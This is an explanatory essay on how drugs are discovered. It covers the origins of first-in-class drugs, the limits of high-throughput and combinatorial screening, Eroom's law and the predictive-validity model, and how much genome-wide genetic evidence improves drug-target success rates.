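Gepotidacin did not come from any of the five leads. It blocks two enzymes that bacteria use to untangle their DNA, the same enzymes that ciprofloxacin and other quinolone antibiotics had targeted for decades. It binds to them differently, so it can work where resistance has defeated the quinolones. Gepotidacin probably traces back to a screen of some kind. *The Macromolecular Machines that Duplicate the Escherichia coli Chromosome* attributes the discovery of GSK299423, an earlier GSK compound from the same family, to random high-throughput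 screening. If so, robotic screening found a new kind of molecule for an old target, and the search of the genome for new targets contributed little.

The screen was also a small part of the work. Vallance's slides show gepotidacin, under its code GSK2140944, as the fourth compound in a series. The first three carried risks of damaging DNA, the liver, and the testes and eyes. Approval came 27 years after the programme started.

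### Two counts of first-in-class drugs

Antibiotics alone are not a fair test of screening, so researchers have also traced the origin of every first-in-class drug from a given period. The two best-known studies of this kind seem to contradict each other.

David Swinney and Jason Anthony's *How were new medicines discovered?* (2011) covers the drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2008. Target-based work starts from a chosen protein and looks for something that acts on it. Phenotypic screening starts from an effect on whole cells or organisms, such as the death of bacteria, and researchers may not work out the mechanism until later. Of 50 first-in-class small molecules, 28 came from phenotypic screening and 17 from target-based work, even though the industry had concentrated on targets. Another 25 first-in-class drugs were biologics, which are large molecules such as antibodies.

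Three Novartis scientists repeated the exercise in 2014 for approvals from 1999 to 2013. They credited target-based work with 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs and phenotypic screening with only eight.

| | Swinney and Anthony | Novartis scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals covered | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Biologics | 25, in a category of their own | 33, included in target-based |
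| Target-based small molecules | 17 | 45 |
| Phenotypic screening | 28 | 8 |
| Developed from known active compounds | 5, from natural substances | 25 |
| Other | – | 2 |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. The Novartis total of 78 includes 33 biologics, which Swinney and Anthony counted separately. Among small molecules, the Novartis figures are 45 from targets and 33 from other starting points, a much narrower lead.

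The Novartis scientists also reserved the term "phenotypic screening" for tests of many, mostly random, compounds. They put drugs that chemists had developed from a compound with known effects in a separate group. Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, is a derivative of a plant compound known since 1912 to act like nicotine. Nitisinone, for a rare metabolic disease, came from a family of weedkillers. Both are on Swinney and Anthony's list of phenotypic discoveries, which the University of Trieste's *Come vengono scoperti i nuovi farmaci* reproduces, but neither came from the kind of large screen the Novartis scientists meant.

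The studies use different definitions of "first-in-class." Swinney and Anthony (2011) looked for a new molecular mechanism, while the Novartis scientists (2014) looked for a new target or pathway and counted only the first drug to act on it. Aripiprazole, a schizophrenia drug that partly activates a receptor older drugs block, counts as a phenotypic success in the 2011 study but does not appear in the 2014 one. The antibiotic linezolid and GSK's retapamulin are also missing from the later list. Under the 2014 definition, gepotidacin would probably not be first-in-class, because quinolones acted on its targets first.

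Timing explains much of the rest. The Novartis scientists found that the median time from the first publication of a drug's underlying idea to its approval was 20 years for target-based drugs and 25 for the others. The idea behind a typical target-based drug approved between 1999 and 2008 was therefore first published between 1979 and 1988, but companies could not easily work on chosen proteins until the mid-1980s, and high-throughput screening matured only in the early 1990s. A study of approvals through 2008 would have missed most of what those tools produced.

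Swinney and Anthony had considered whether the new methods were only slow to pay off. If so, the target-based total should have been catching up during the decade, and they saw little sign of that. The Novartis data are also inconclusive. Target-based drugs outnumbered the others in most years after 2003, but there was no statistically significant trend over the full 15 years. The long delays are well documented, so the 2011 study was probably done too early to assess target-based work fairly, though nobody can say by how much.

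In the Novartis data, 45 of 80 small molecules (56%) came from target-based discovery. Swinney and Anthony describe an era that focused heavily on targets, which suggests that 56% was a poor return, but neither study measures what each method cost.

Neither study isolates the effect of automation. Chemists designed some target-based drugs from a known compound and the protein's structure, without a large screen, and robots can also run phenotypic screens. The most relevant figures may be the less noticed ones for drugs that followed an existing mechanism, of which Swinney and Anthony credited 83 to target-based screening and 30 to phenotypic screening. Counting these alongside the first-in-class drugs, only 17% of the target-based drugs were first-in-class, against 48% of the phenotypic ones. On these figures, target-based screening mostly added drugs that worked in the same ways as existing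 ones.

### The screeners' defence

By the early 2000s, critics blamed screening for the industry's falling productivity and said it stifled creativity. *HTS and hit finding in academia* describes "considerable investment without the anticipated stream of new chemical entities". In 2011 a group of screening specialists published a reply that called both charges myths and argued that screening is a proven tool, essential for finding new chemical structures that act on a target.

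Their case is strongest where chemists had no useful molecule to start from. HIV enters many cells through a human protein called CCR5. The natural molecules that bind to CCR5 are proteins, which chemists can't easily turn into a pill. Pfizer screened its collection, found small molecules that bound to CCR5, and spent years improving them into maraviroc, which the FDA approved in 2007 as the first drug of its kind. Sitagliptin, the first of a widely used class of diabetes drugs, also started from screening hits at Merck. Someone might have found another route to either drug, but probably not one as quick.

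Screeners also point out that they control only one early step. David Burns, who managed screening at Abbott Laboratories, told the trade journalist McGee that the method is "not the panacea", and others in the article argued that the investments were only starting to mature. Screeners' limited control is a fair answer to anyone who blames them for failures in clinical trials, but it also means that more screening cannot by itself bring more drugs. Screening works as its defenders say, with 80% of campaigns giving a lead, but that figure measures only the early step.

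### Two drugs in 39 years

Combinatorial chemistry did much worse as a source of new drugs. Since the 1990s, David Newman and Gordon Cragg, formerly of the US National Cancer Institute, have tracked where drugs come from. Their 2020 review, *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Nearly Four Decades*, covers 1,881 drugs approved worldwide between 1981 and September 2019. They found only two that began in a combinatorial library, and called one of them "a little speculative". Their earlier reviews found none by 2002 and one by 2006.

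The two drugs are sorafenib, for cancer, and ataluren, for a muscle-wasting disease. Sorafenib owes a lot to ordinary screening, because Bayer and its partner Onyx first found a weak hit among about 200,000 compounds and then made about 1,000 related compounds to improve it. Ataluren reached the European market in 2014, but the European Commission declined to renew its approval in 2025. Compounds from plants, microbes and other living things have led to far more drugs. *Natural product-derived compounds in clinical trials and drug approvals* counts 58 drugs related to such compounds launched between January 2014 and June 2025.

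Yet Newman and Cragg write that combinatorial chemistry's power to improve a structure already known to be active "is without par". Suppose an active compound has three positions that chemists can change, with 20 options for each. A library of 8,000 compounds covers every combination. Most will be worse than the original, but they all resemble something that already works, so some are likely to be better, and chemists can use the pattern of results to decide where to look next. A library of 8,000 compounds built from scratch has no active compound as its starting point, so all of them may be useless.

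This resembles the pattern in computer algebra, which helped most when people already knew what they wanted to calculate. It also means that Newman and Cragg's count of two drugs understates what the technology contributed. Combinatorial methods helped produce many approved drugs that Newman and Cragg attribute to other origins, and probably shortened the work on them, although nobody has measured by how much.

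### Smaller libraries and DNA barcodes

Companies responded by making libraries smaller. As early as 2003, Newman and Cragg noticed a move from huge collections to sets of about 100 to 3,000 compounds, often with features borrowed from natural products. They mention a library of only 96 compounds that gave a potent and selective blocker of a family of enzymes. Chemists also chose compounds for larger general collections more carefully. For the neglected-disease library, they used filters to keep only compounds that would be good starting points for further work.

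Fragment screening takes this furthest. It tests a few thousand very small molecules, called fragments, instead of complete drug-like ones. Fragments usually bind weakly, so chemists enlarge one that binds or join it to another. If a drug consists of two fragments, testing 3,000 of them separately is a rough first pass over 9 million pairs. The method has led to dozens of clinical compounds and eight approved drugs, according to *Fragment-to-Lead Medicinal Chemistry Publications in 2024* (2025). One of the eight is vemurafenib, a melanoma drug approved by the FDA in 2011, which Newman and Cragg list as a possible third combinatorial drug under a loose definition. Eight drugs from libraries of a few thousand is a much better record than two combinatorial drugs from libraries of up to millions, although the methods differ in more than library size.

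At the same time, split-and-pool synthesis came back on a far larger scale in DNA-encoded libraries, where each compound is attached to a strand of DNA instead of a bead. Whenever chemists add a building block, they also add a short piece of DNA that identifies it, so the finished strand records how they made the compound. *On-DNA photochemical methods for expanding DNA-encoded library (DEL) chemical space* describes the screening step, in which researchers mix the whole library with the target protein in a single experiment and wash away everything that does not stick. They then copy and sequence the remaining DNA to identify the compounds that bound.

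With 1,000 building blocks and three rounds, 3,000 reactions give a billion compounds. *Expansion of DNA-Encoded Library Hits Using Generative Chemistry and Ultra-Large Compound Catalogs* reports that libraries of that size are now routine and find hits at least as efficiently as ordinary screening. One such experiment tests perhaps thirty times as many compounds as GSK's entire antibacterial campaign did in seven years. GSK has used the method on bacterial targets too. In *Prioritizing multiple therapeutic targets in parallel using automated DNA-encoded library screening*, Machutta, Kollmann and colleagues (2017) tested hundreds of proteins, including sets from two dangerous bacteria, and ranked each protein by how many compounds bound to it. The ranking shows a company early which targets chemists can hope to reach, which GSK had to spend heavily to learn in the 1990s.

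The new libraries share some of the weaknesses of the old ones. Binding to a purified protein does not show that a compound blocks the protein or can get into a cell. Adding another round is the easiest way to multiply the number of compounds, but it also makes the molecules bigger. If each building block adds about 150 daltons (one dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom), three rounds give a molecule of about 450 daltons and four rounds give one of about 600. Large molecules tend to make poor pills, and *Building Block-Centric Approach to DNA-Encoded Library Design* reports that Pfizer ignores hits above 600 daltons.

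The companies that sell the technology now give the same advice as its critics. X-Chem (2026), which builds DNA-encoded libraries, recommends putting balanced chemical properties ahead of library size. It counts eight clinical candidates from its own libraries, meaning compounds in or near human trials rather than approved drugs.

### Where candidates come from now

Clinical candidates, the compounds that companies choose to test in people, give a more recent picture than approvals do. Brown and Boström (2018), in *Where Do Recent Small Molecule Clinical Development Candidates Come From*, traced 66 of them from papers in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*. Of these, 43% started from compounds already known from the literature, patents or earlier projects, and random high-throughput screening supplied 29%. According to BiopharmaTrend's summary of the study, the other main sources were design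 from a protein's structure (14%), screens of small focused sets (8%) and fragments (5%).

Screening therefore supplied about half of the candidates that did not start from a known compound. Its total contribution may be larger, because some of the known compounds presumably came from earlier screens at other companies. But these are only the candidates that chemists chose to write up in one journal, and most candidates never become drugs.

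The newer set of 156 candidates, from papers published between 2018 and 2021, was similar. Known molecules were again a popular starting point, and Cambridge MedChem Consulting notes that very few candidates came from phenotypic screens, despite the interest in them after Swinney and Anthony's study. By one count, virtual screening, in which a program chooses the compounds a laboratory will test, supplied only about 1% of the candidates.

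## Why did a hundredfold rise in throughput not bring more drugs per dollar?

Studies of the origins of drugs credit screening with a fair number of them, but leave out what the drugs cost. Robots and other tools made many steps of drug research at least a hundred times faster, but over the same period the industry got fewer new drugs per dollar.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research and development, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named the trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer chips' density. They put the total fall from 1950 to 2010 at about 80-fold. Scannell's later work rounds this to a hundredfold, which is also what sixty years of halving every nine years would give.

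Scannell writes in the OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, so the fall in drugs per dollar came from rising spending, most of it on drugs that failed.

The tools improved over the same period. Scannell and Bosley (2016) note in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s, and that the labour needed to work out a protein's shape with X-rays fell at least a thousandfold. The cost of screening a compound against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. If the speed of these steps had been holding the industry back, new drugs should have become cheaper to develop.

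### Four proposed causes

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. One is the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if the Beatles' records were free, nobody ever tired of them, and every new song had to be better. A company with a new blood-pressure drug is in a similar position, because doctors can already prescribe good drugs whose patents have expired. The company must either prove in a large trial that its drug is better or turn to a disease that nobody can treat yet, which is usually harder.

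The "cautious regulator" problem is that safety rules tighten after each scandal and rarely loosen. Since 1962, in response to the birth defects caused by thalidomide, the US has required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. In Lubroth's interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says he would now rename this cause, since regulators probably reflect what society expects and most people would not want to go back to the way doctors experimented on patients in 1950.

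The paper also blamed a "throw money at it" tendency. Research earned excellent returns until about 2000, so companies could afford to respond to problems by adding staff and budget.

The remaining cause is the "basic research–brute force" bias. Scannell and his colleagues argued that the industry overestimated how much molecular biology and large-scale screening improve a compound's chance of being safe and effective in people. Unlike the other three causes, which could have raised costs even if automation had worked as well as hoped, this one implies that automation helped less than people thought. In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley showed mathematically how that could happen.

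### What has happened since 2010

The long decline stopped around 2010, and the number of approvals has roughly doubled since. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) counts 46 new drugs in 2025 and an average of about 47 a year over the decade, ranging from 22 in 2016 to 59 in 2018. The agency calls 20 of the 46 first-in-class, including gepotidacin.

Drugs for rare diseases account for a large part of the recovery. Half of the drugs approved in 2025 treat conditions that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Many rare diseases have a simple genetic cause, so researchers can build laboratory models that closely resemble the illness. Cancer researchers have made similar progress by matching drugs to genetically defined types of tumour. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) also cites evidence that managers became more interested in finding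 out whether a drug works than in keeping its project alive. This shift leaves each new drug with fewer eligible patients, so a count of approvals exaggerates the recovery.

Estimates differ on whether drugs per dollar have risen. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* reports that the industry's research spending grew by 26% between 2008 and 2019, after adjusting for medical inflation. If approvals doubled over roughly the same years, drugs per dollar rose by about 60%. Scannell's OECD essay describes a "modest uptick", though he told Lubroth more recently that the trend has been flat since 2010. Either way, the change is small compared with an 80-fold fall.

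The largest drug companies' costs have kept rising. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts their average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) puts it at $2.23 billion in 2024 and $2.67 billion in 2025. US consumer prices rose by nearly half between 2010 and 2025, so the real increase is probably about 50%. Deloitte divides spending by the number of drugs in late-stage development, not by approvals, and its group of companies grew from 12 to 20, so its figures do not measure quite the same thing as Eroom's law. Expected returns on research recovered to 7.0% in 2025, but would have been 2.9% without the new obesity and diabetes drugs.

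Estimates of the cost of a single drug are even less certain. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* gives a range of $161 million to $4.54 billion, depending on what researchers include. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares two well-known studies, one that found a median of $985 million using public data, mostly on small and mid-sized companies, and another that found about $2.8 billion using confidential data from ten large companies. A trend within one series is therefore more informative than any single estimate.

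### A cheap test and a true outcome

Scannell and Bosley treat drug research as a series of decisions about which candidates to drop. Their central concept is predictive validity, or how well a cheap test's ranking of candidates matches the ranking that results in patients would give. Predictive validity differs from reliability, which Z′ measures.

In the simplest version of their model, each candidate has two numbers. Y is its score on the cheap test, and R is how well it would really do in patients, which nobody knows until after the trials. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them, ρ, is the test's predictive validity. If ρ is 1, the test ranks candidates perfectly, and if it is 0, the company might as well choose by lottery. The calculation then goes as follows:

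1. Set a threshold for R, above which a candidate is good enough to become a drug. If 1% of candidates are good enough, the threshold is 2.33.
2. Set a threshold for Y, above which the company takes a candidate forward. If it takes the top one in a thousand, the threshold is 3.09.
3. Work out what share of the candidates above the second threshold are also above the first. This is the share of the company's choices that are right.

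In the model, higher throughput allows a stricter threshold for Y. A company that can test ten times as many compounds can take forward the top one in 10,000 instead of the top one in 1,000 and still have as many candidates for the next stage. The table applies the model to an invented case in which 1% of candidates are good.

| Correlation between test and outcome | Share good, taking the top 1 in 1,000 | Share good, taking the top 1 in 10,000 |
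|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% |

With a correlation of 0.4, a tenfold increase in throughput raises the share of good candidates from 14% to 21%. Improving the test's correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 without extra throughput raises the share to 23%. With a correlation of 0.1, the tenfold increase has almost no effect.

Scannell and Bosley also found that, over much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in the correlation often mattered more than a tenfold change in throughput, and sometimes more than a hundredfold one. Higher throughput helped a lot only when the test was already good and good candidates were very rare.

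Scannell and colleagues estimate that the difference between a correlation of 0.5 and one of 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for every drug that enters human trials. Textbooks often put both values in a single "medium" category, and most scientists would regard a difference of 0.1 as noise.

A real project uses several tests in a row, and Scannell and Bosley work through an example with four. One candidate in ten is good, each test accepts the top tenth of scores, and all the tests correlate equally with one another and with the true outcome. If every correlation is 0.9, the company screens 22 candidates for each good one it finds, not far above the ten that a perfect process would need, and 9% of the candidates that pass all four tests are bad. If every correlation is 0.3, it screens about 739 for each good one, and 52% of those that pass are bad.

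Several mediocre tests do not make up for the lack of a good one. In the same example, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome in patients requires 14 candidates per success, while two tests at 0.7 require 33 and three at 0.6 require 70. Choices based on the single test are also more accurate. An extra test can even make the choices worse if it agrees closely with an earlier test but poorly with the outcome in patients. A result in mice that confirms a result in cells is therefore weak evidence if both tests can be wrong for the same reason.

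### What a hundredfold more candidates is worth

A related calculation, not in Scannell and Bosley's paper, shows the value of throughput more directly. It gives the true quality, on average, of the candidate a company takes forward if it tests N candidates and picks the one with the best score.

With the same bell curves, a candidate's true quality is ρ times its score plus a random part that is independent of the score and averages zero. The expected quality of the highest-scoring candidate is therefore ρ times the expected highest score. If scores follow a standard bell curve, the expected highest score is about 3.85 among 10,000 candidates and 4.86 among a million.

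| Candidates tested | Expected top score | Expected true quality at ρ = 0.32 | At ρ = 0.40 | At ρ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.23 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.56 | 1.94 | 2.43 |
| 100,000,000 | 5.71 | 1.83 | 2.28 | 2.85 |

If test scores have a correlation of 0.40 with true quality, testing a million candidates instead of 10,000 raises the winner's expected quality from 1.54 to 1.94 standard deviations. Testing only 10,000 with a correlation of 0.50 gives 1.93. A hundredfold increase in throughput therefore helps about as much as raising the correlation by 0.1. The next hundredfold increase would help less, because extreme scores become rare so quickly that the expected maximum grows very slowly.

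By the same calculation, a modest drop in correlation can cancel the benefit. Suppose a company replaces a slow test that has a correlation of 0.40 with a robotic one that handles a hundred times as many compounds but has a correlation of 0.32. The expected quality of the winner rises only from 1.54 to 1.56. If the new test's correlation is 0.25, the company ends up with worse candidates than before.

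In the search for antibiotics, the use of less informative tests may have outweighed the gain in throughput. Scannell and colleagues write that screens of a few hundred compounds in live animals around 1930 were more productive than screens, including GSK's, of about ten million compounds against isolated targets around 2000. Unlike a test on a purified enzyme, a test in an infected animal shows whether a compound reaches the bacteria, kills them and spares the host.

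Progress on hepatitis C drugs, for example, depended on a better test. For years chemists had no practical way to look for drugs that act directly on the virus, because it did not multiply reliably in laboratory cells. Then researchers made "replicons", pieces of viral RNA that copy themselves in cultured cells, which let companies screen compounds and improve the ones that worked.

Higher throughput still helps. The extra candidates add 0.50 to the winner's expected quality when the correlation is 0.50, but only 0.33 when it is 0.32. Scannell told Lubroth that "the best thing is quality plus quantity".

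### Why good disease models drop out of use

A model here means anything that stands in for a patient, such as a dish of cells or a mouse with an artificial form of the disease. Scannell and Bosley argue that companies tend to abandon the best models and keep the poor ones.

Models of stomach acid are their clearest example. Acid secretion in animals is a good guide to acid secretion in people, so chemists used these models to find two excellent classes of drug for ulcers and heartburn. When the patents expired, generic copies became available, often at about a tenth of the original price. A company could then hardly make money from another good acid drug, so the models fell out of commercial use. By 2022 more than 90% of US prescriptions were for generic drugs, up from about a third in 1994.

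Poor disease models don't lead to good drugs, so the disease remains untreated, the market stays open, and companies keep using the models because they have nothing better. Research therefore drifts towards diseases with bad models, such as advanced Alzheimer's. If this drift slowly lowers the average correlation between results in models and results in patients, it can cancel a large rise in throughput.

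Cancer research relied for decades on models that were good for only a few cancers. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute routinely tested compounds on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells, and from 1985 on 60 lines of human cancer cells. Cells that grow well in a laboratory divide quickly, as they do in some blood cancers, which double in mass in one to four days. Some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The drugs that came out of this testing cured many childhood leukaemias, Hodgkin's lymphomas and testicular cancers, but did little for most patients with other advanced tumours. Researchers had known since the 1960s that growth rate predicts the response to such drugs.

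Better models are also a poor investment for whoever builds them. Once a company publishes early results in patients, competitors can see which target it is pursuing and make their own drugs against it without paying for the model. Scannell says academics have little incentive to do the work either, because checking whether a mouse responds to drugs as people do is slow and rarely leads to a prestigious paper. He calls such models public goods in his OECD essay and thinks companies invest too much in new compounds, which they can patent, and too little in ways of judging them.

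### How much of the decline this explains

No one has shown directly that predictive validity has fallen, and there is no series of correlations by decade to compare with the series of costs. To measure how well a test's results correlate with outcomes in patients, a company would have to give people a representative sample of candidates, including some that did badly on the test. In practice it gives people only the candidates that did well, so it never finds out how many good drugs it rejected. It would also need a sample in the hundreds to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7. Scannell and colleagues admit that predictive validity is largely impossible to measure directly, and they recommend structured expert judgement instead.

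Comparing diseases provides indirect evidence. One study they cite examined about 15,000 pairings of a drug mechanism with a disease. Some mechanisms succeeded in trials every time, including the leading class of acid-reducing drugs for duodenal ulcers, while cancer drugs as a whole had very low success rates. This fits the theory, but stomach acid may be easier to control than a tumour, whatever model researchers use.

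The model's results also depend on its assumptions. Scannell and Bosley's main analysis used bell curves, which make extraordinary candidates extremely rare. When they repeated it with other distributions, the results were often similar but sometimes different. If a few compounds are far better than the rest and a cheap test can identify them, testing more compounds helps more than the tables indicate. But the highest scores in a real screen often come from artefacts, and then testing more helps less. The model is also meant for the early stages of research, when fewer than a tenth of candidates are good.

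The largest difficulty is that the decline is too big for a falling success rate alone to explain. Scannell says that about 90% of projects that reach human trials fail. Even if every drug tested in people in 1950 had succeeded, a fall to one in ten would have raised the cost per approved drug only about tenfold, assuming that each trial cost the same. Wasted laboratory work would add something, but the rest of the 80-fold rise in cost per drug has to come mainly from higher spending on each candidate.

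The Century of Biology argues that clinical trials are the main driver of Eroom's law. It cites a 2024 report for the US health department in which laboratory and animal work accounts for only 7% of the direct cost of a drug. George Yancopoulos, a founder of the drug company Regeneron, says that a trial cost about $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000. Stricter regulation and the need to beat good existing drugs both make trials bigger, however good the cheap tests are.

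Expensive trials, however, make it more important to choose good candidates. If a company spends $200 million testing each drug in people and one in ten succeeds, it spends $2 billion per success. Better early tests that raised the success rate to one in five would save $1 billion per successful drug, far more than the tests are likely to cost. The falling validity of early tests is therefore a good explanation of why greater throughput failed to reduce costs, but it is probably not the main reason costs rose so much.

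Scannell and Bosley argue that the common explanation for the decline, that the easiest drugs have already been found, is nearly circular, because the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is usually that finding them costs more. Many compounds and targets remain untried. Their own theory is more precise, and holds that researchers have run out of diseases that have a good model but no cheap treatment.

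The recovery since 2010 is some of the best evidence for their theory, because approvals rose most where genetics had given researchers better models of a disease. It is not conclusive, because trials for rare diseases are usually small and US law gives the companies that run them tax credits and extra protection from competitors, which could also explain the rise.

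## Did genome-wide screening find better drug targets?

Results in cells and mice often fail to predict what a drug will do in patients, but human genetics provides evidence from people. Someone who inherits a broken copy of a gene makes less of its protein, much as if they had taken a drug against that protein all their life. If such people seldom have heart attacks, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent heart attacks in others. Since about 2007, geneticists have searched the whole genome for such links between genes and disease, in studies of thousands and later millions of people.

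### Why the threshold is so strict

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) looks for common single-letter differences in DNA that patients carry more often than healthy people do. Chips read several hundred thousand of these variants from a blood or saliva sample. Software then infers millions more from a reference set of complete genomes, because people usually inherit neighbouring variants together. Geneticists adjust for ancestry because otherwise a harmless variant that is common in one population could look like a cause of a disease that is also common there.

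Suppose a variant appears on 22% of patients' chromosomes and 20% of healthy people's. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. With 10,000 per group, the probability falls to about one in a million, and with 20,000, to about four in a trillion.

The genome contains roughly a million common variants that vary independently of one another, so a study of a disease with no genetic causes would still turn up about one result with a p-value below one in a million. Geneticists therefore divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by a million and accept only results with p-values below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Such a study then has about one chance in twenty of reporting any false links. The variant in the example misses this threshold with 10,000 people in each group and passes it easily with 20,000.

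### The guesses it replaced

When reading DNA was slow, researchers guessed which gene might matter and tested one or two variants in it, often in a few hundred people and with the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Most findings from these candidate-gene studies did not replicate. In 2002 Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed 166 reported associations that researchers had tested at least three times, and only six had replicated consistently.

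Depression attracted many such studies. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues re-tested the 18 genes that researchers had each studied at least ten times in connection with depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They fixed their analyses in advance and tried several definitions of depression. They also tested the popular idea that some variants matter only in people who have experienced childhood abuse or poverty. They found no clear evidence for any of the 18 genes, which as a group were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

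Most of these findings were false because real effects are rare, which is also why most first hits in a robotic drug screen are false. If one guess in 100 is right and a small study detects a real effect one time in five, testing 1,000 guesses at a significance threshold of 0.05 produces two true findings and about 50 false ones. Geneticists spent years building on their findings, whereas a drug company can retest its hits within weeks.

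Genome-wide studies produced more findings, and more reliable ones. The chips removed the need to guess which genes to test, the strict threshold accounted for the number of tests, and cheap genotyping made samples large enough to pass it. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100,526 studies and linked 15,641 genes, 78% of all human protein-coding genes, to at least one trait. A link to some trait is therefore almost no evidence that a gene would make a good drug target.

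### From a signal to a gene

A GWAS points to a stretch of DNA, and about 90% of the variants it finds lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. Many probably affect the activity of a nearby gene, but it is often unclear which one. Open Targets, a partnership of research institutes and drug companies, trained a program to score the candidate genes.

Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery*, tested methods for picking the causal gene near a GWAS signal against the results of drug development. They used 992 target-disease pairs in which the target's gene lay near a GWAS signal. Picking the gene closest to the signal predicted approval about as well as the Open Targets score did (odds ratios of 3.8 and 3.4). A third method, which looks for variants that also change a gene's activity, did not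 predict approval. When it chose a gene other than the nearest, it picked the target of an approved drug once in 34 attempts.

### How much genetic support helps

*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) gives an influential estimate of how much genetic evidence helps drug companies. It compared 29,476 target-disease pairs that companies had worked on since 2000 with 81,939 gene-trait links. It counted a pair as genetically supported if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 2,166 pairs.

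They then divided the success rate of supported pairings by that of unsupported ones:

relative success = (supported pairings that succeeded / all supported pairings) ÷ (unsupported pairings that succeeded / all unsupported pairings)

Minikel and colleagues found that genetically supported pairings were 2.6 times as likely as unsupported ones to go from the first human trials to approval. For example, the ratio would be 2.6 if 260 of 1,000 supported pairings (26%) and 1,000 of 10,000 unsupported ones (10%) were approved.

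Genetic support helps most in phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, give a ratio of 1.57 for phase II and 1.28 for the large trials of phase III. Support makes almost no difference in phase I (1.08), which mostly tests safety. These ratios do not multiply to the overall 2.6, because a drug still in phase II counts as having passed phase I but is left out of the overall figure until its trials end.

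The ratio also varies by field. It was above 2 in 11 of 17 therapy areas and above 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases, but it was not clearly different from 1 for skin, eye and musculoskeletal diseases. The strength of the evidence matters too. The ratio was 3.7 where researchers know that mutations in one gene cause the disease, which leaves no doubt about the gene involved.

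The genetic testing company 23andMe ran a similar analysis using GWAS of about 7.5 million of its customers, who had mostly reported their illnesses in online surveys. *The impact on clinical success from the 23andMe cohort* (Wang, Karagounis and colleagues) found that adding these data raised the number of supported pairings in human trials from 779 to 1,443. The ratio was almost the same as for public GWAS, despite the much larger sample.

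| Kind of genetic support | Relative success, first human trial to approval |
|---|---|
| All kinds (Minikel and colleagues) | 2.6 |
| Single-gene diseases (Minikel and colleagues) | 3.7 |
| Public GWAS (Wang and colleagues) | 2.2 |
| 23andMe's GWAS (Wang and colleagues) | 2.2 |
| 23andMe's GWAS, most reliable gene assignments (Wang and colleagues) | Up to 4–5 |
| GWAS in Open Targets (Tsepilov and colleagues) | 2.8 |
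| GWAS in Open Targets, strictest definition (Tsepilov and colleagues) | 4.8 |
| All kinds, with pooled public trial records (Kostiuk and colleagues) | 1.5 |

The strictest definition requires a variant that changes the protein, in a gene linked to diseases in two to five therapy areas. Genes linked to many kinds of disease are more common among the targets of trials that companies stopped for safety reasons. Minikel and Nelson (2025) found in *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs* that a side effect is twice as likely if the drug's target has a genetic link to a similar trait.

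The low figure of 1.5 is mostly due to the trial data used. Kostiuk and colleagues reproduced 2.6 with the original commercial database and got 2.9 with one carefully curated public source. Pooling several public registries added so many loosely recorded diseases that the overall success rate rose from 14% to 36%, which limits how large any ratio can be.

Even with a ratio of 2.6, the yield of drug targets can be very low. Two large studies of type 2 diabetes added 645 genes to the 217 already linked to the disease, but only two of the new genes (0.3%) were targets of approved diabetes drugs, compared with four of the 19 genes (21%) behind single-gene forms of diabetes. The ratio compares targets that companies had already chosen for human trials, usually for other reasons as well. GWAS evidence is therefore useful for checking a target that somebody has already chosen, but a list of GWAS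 genes contains very few good targets.

### Did the evidence come first?

Scientists may study a gene's role in a disease because a drug against it already works, which can make evidence linking the two a misleading predictor of drug approval. In *Human genetic evidence is associated with drug approval across therapeutic areas*, Paterson (2026) tried to predict approvals from six kinds of evidence. The number of publications linking a target to a disease was by far the best predictor, probably because scientists write more about a target once a drug against it is on the market.

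A GWAS is less open to this problem because it tests every gene, whether or not a drug targets it. But researchers still have to assign each signal to a gene, and Open Targets trained its scoring program partly on known drug targets. Using that program's scores to show that genetics predicts successful drugs is therefore slightly circular. The result from Ji and colleagues helps because the distance between a variant and a gene does not depend on what anyone knows about drugs.

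Some of the genetic evidence also came too late to help anyone find targets. Minikel and colleagues knew the launch year for 38 approved pairings with GWAS support, and in 18 of them the genetic evidence appeared only in the year of launch or later. For example, doctors had prescribed GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity for years before a study of US veterans linked variants near the gene for the GLP-1 receptor to disease, and those variants had only modest effects. Late evidence can still show that genetics points to the right targets.

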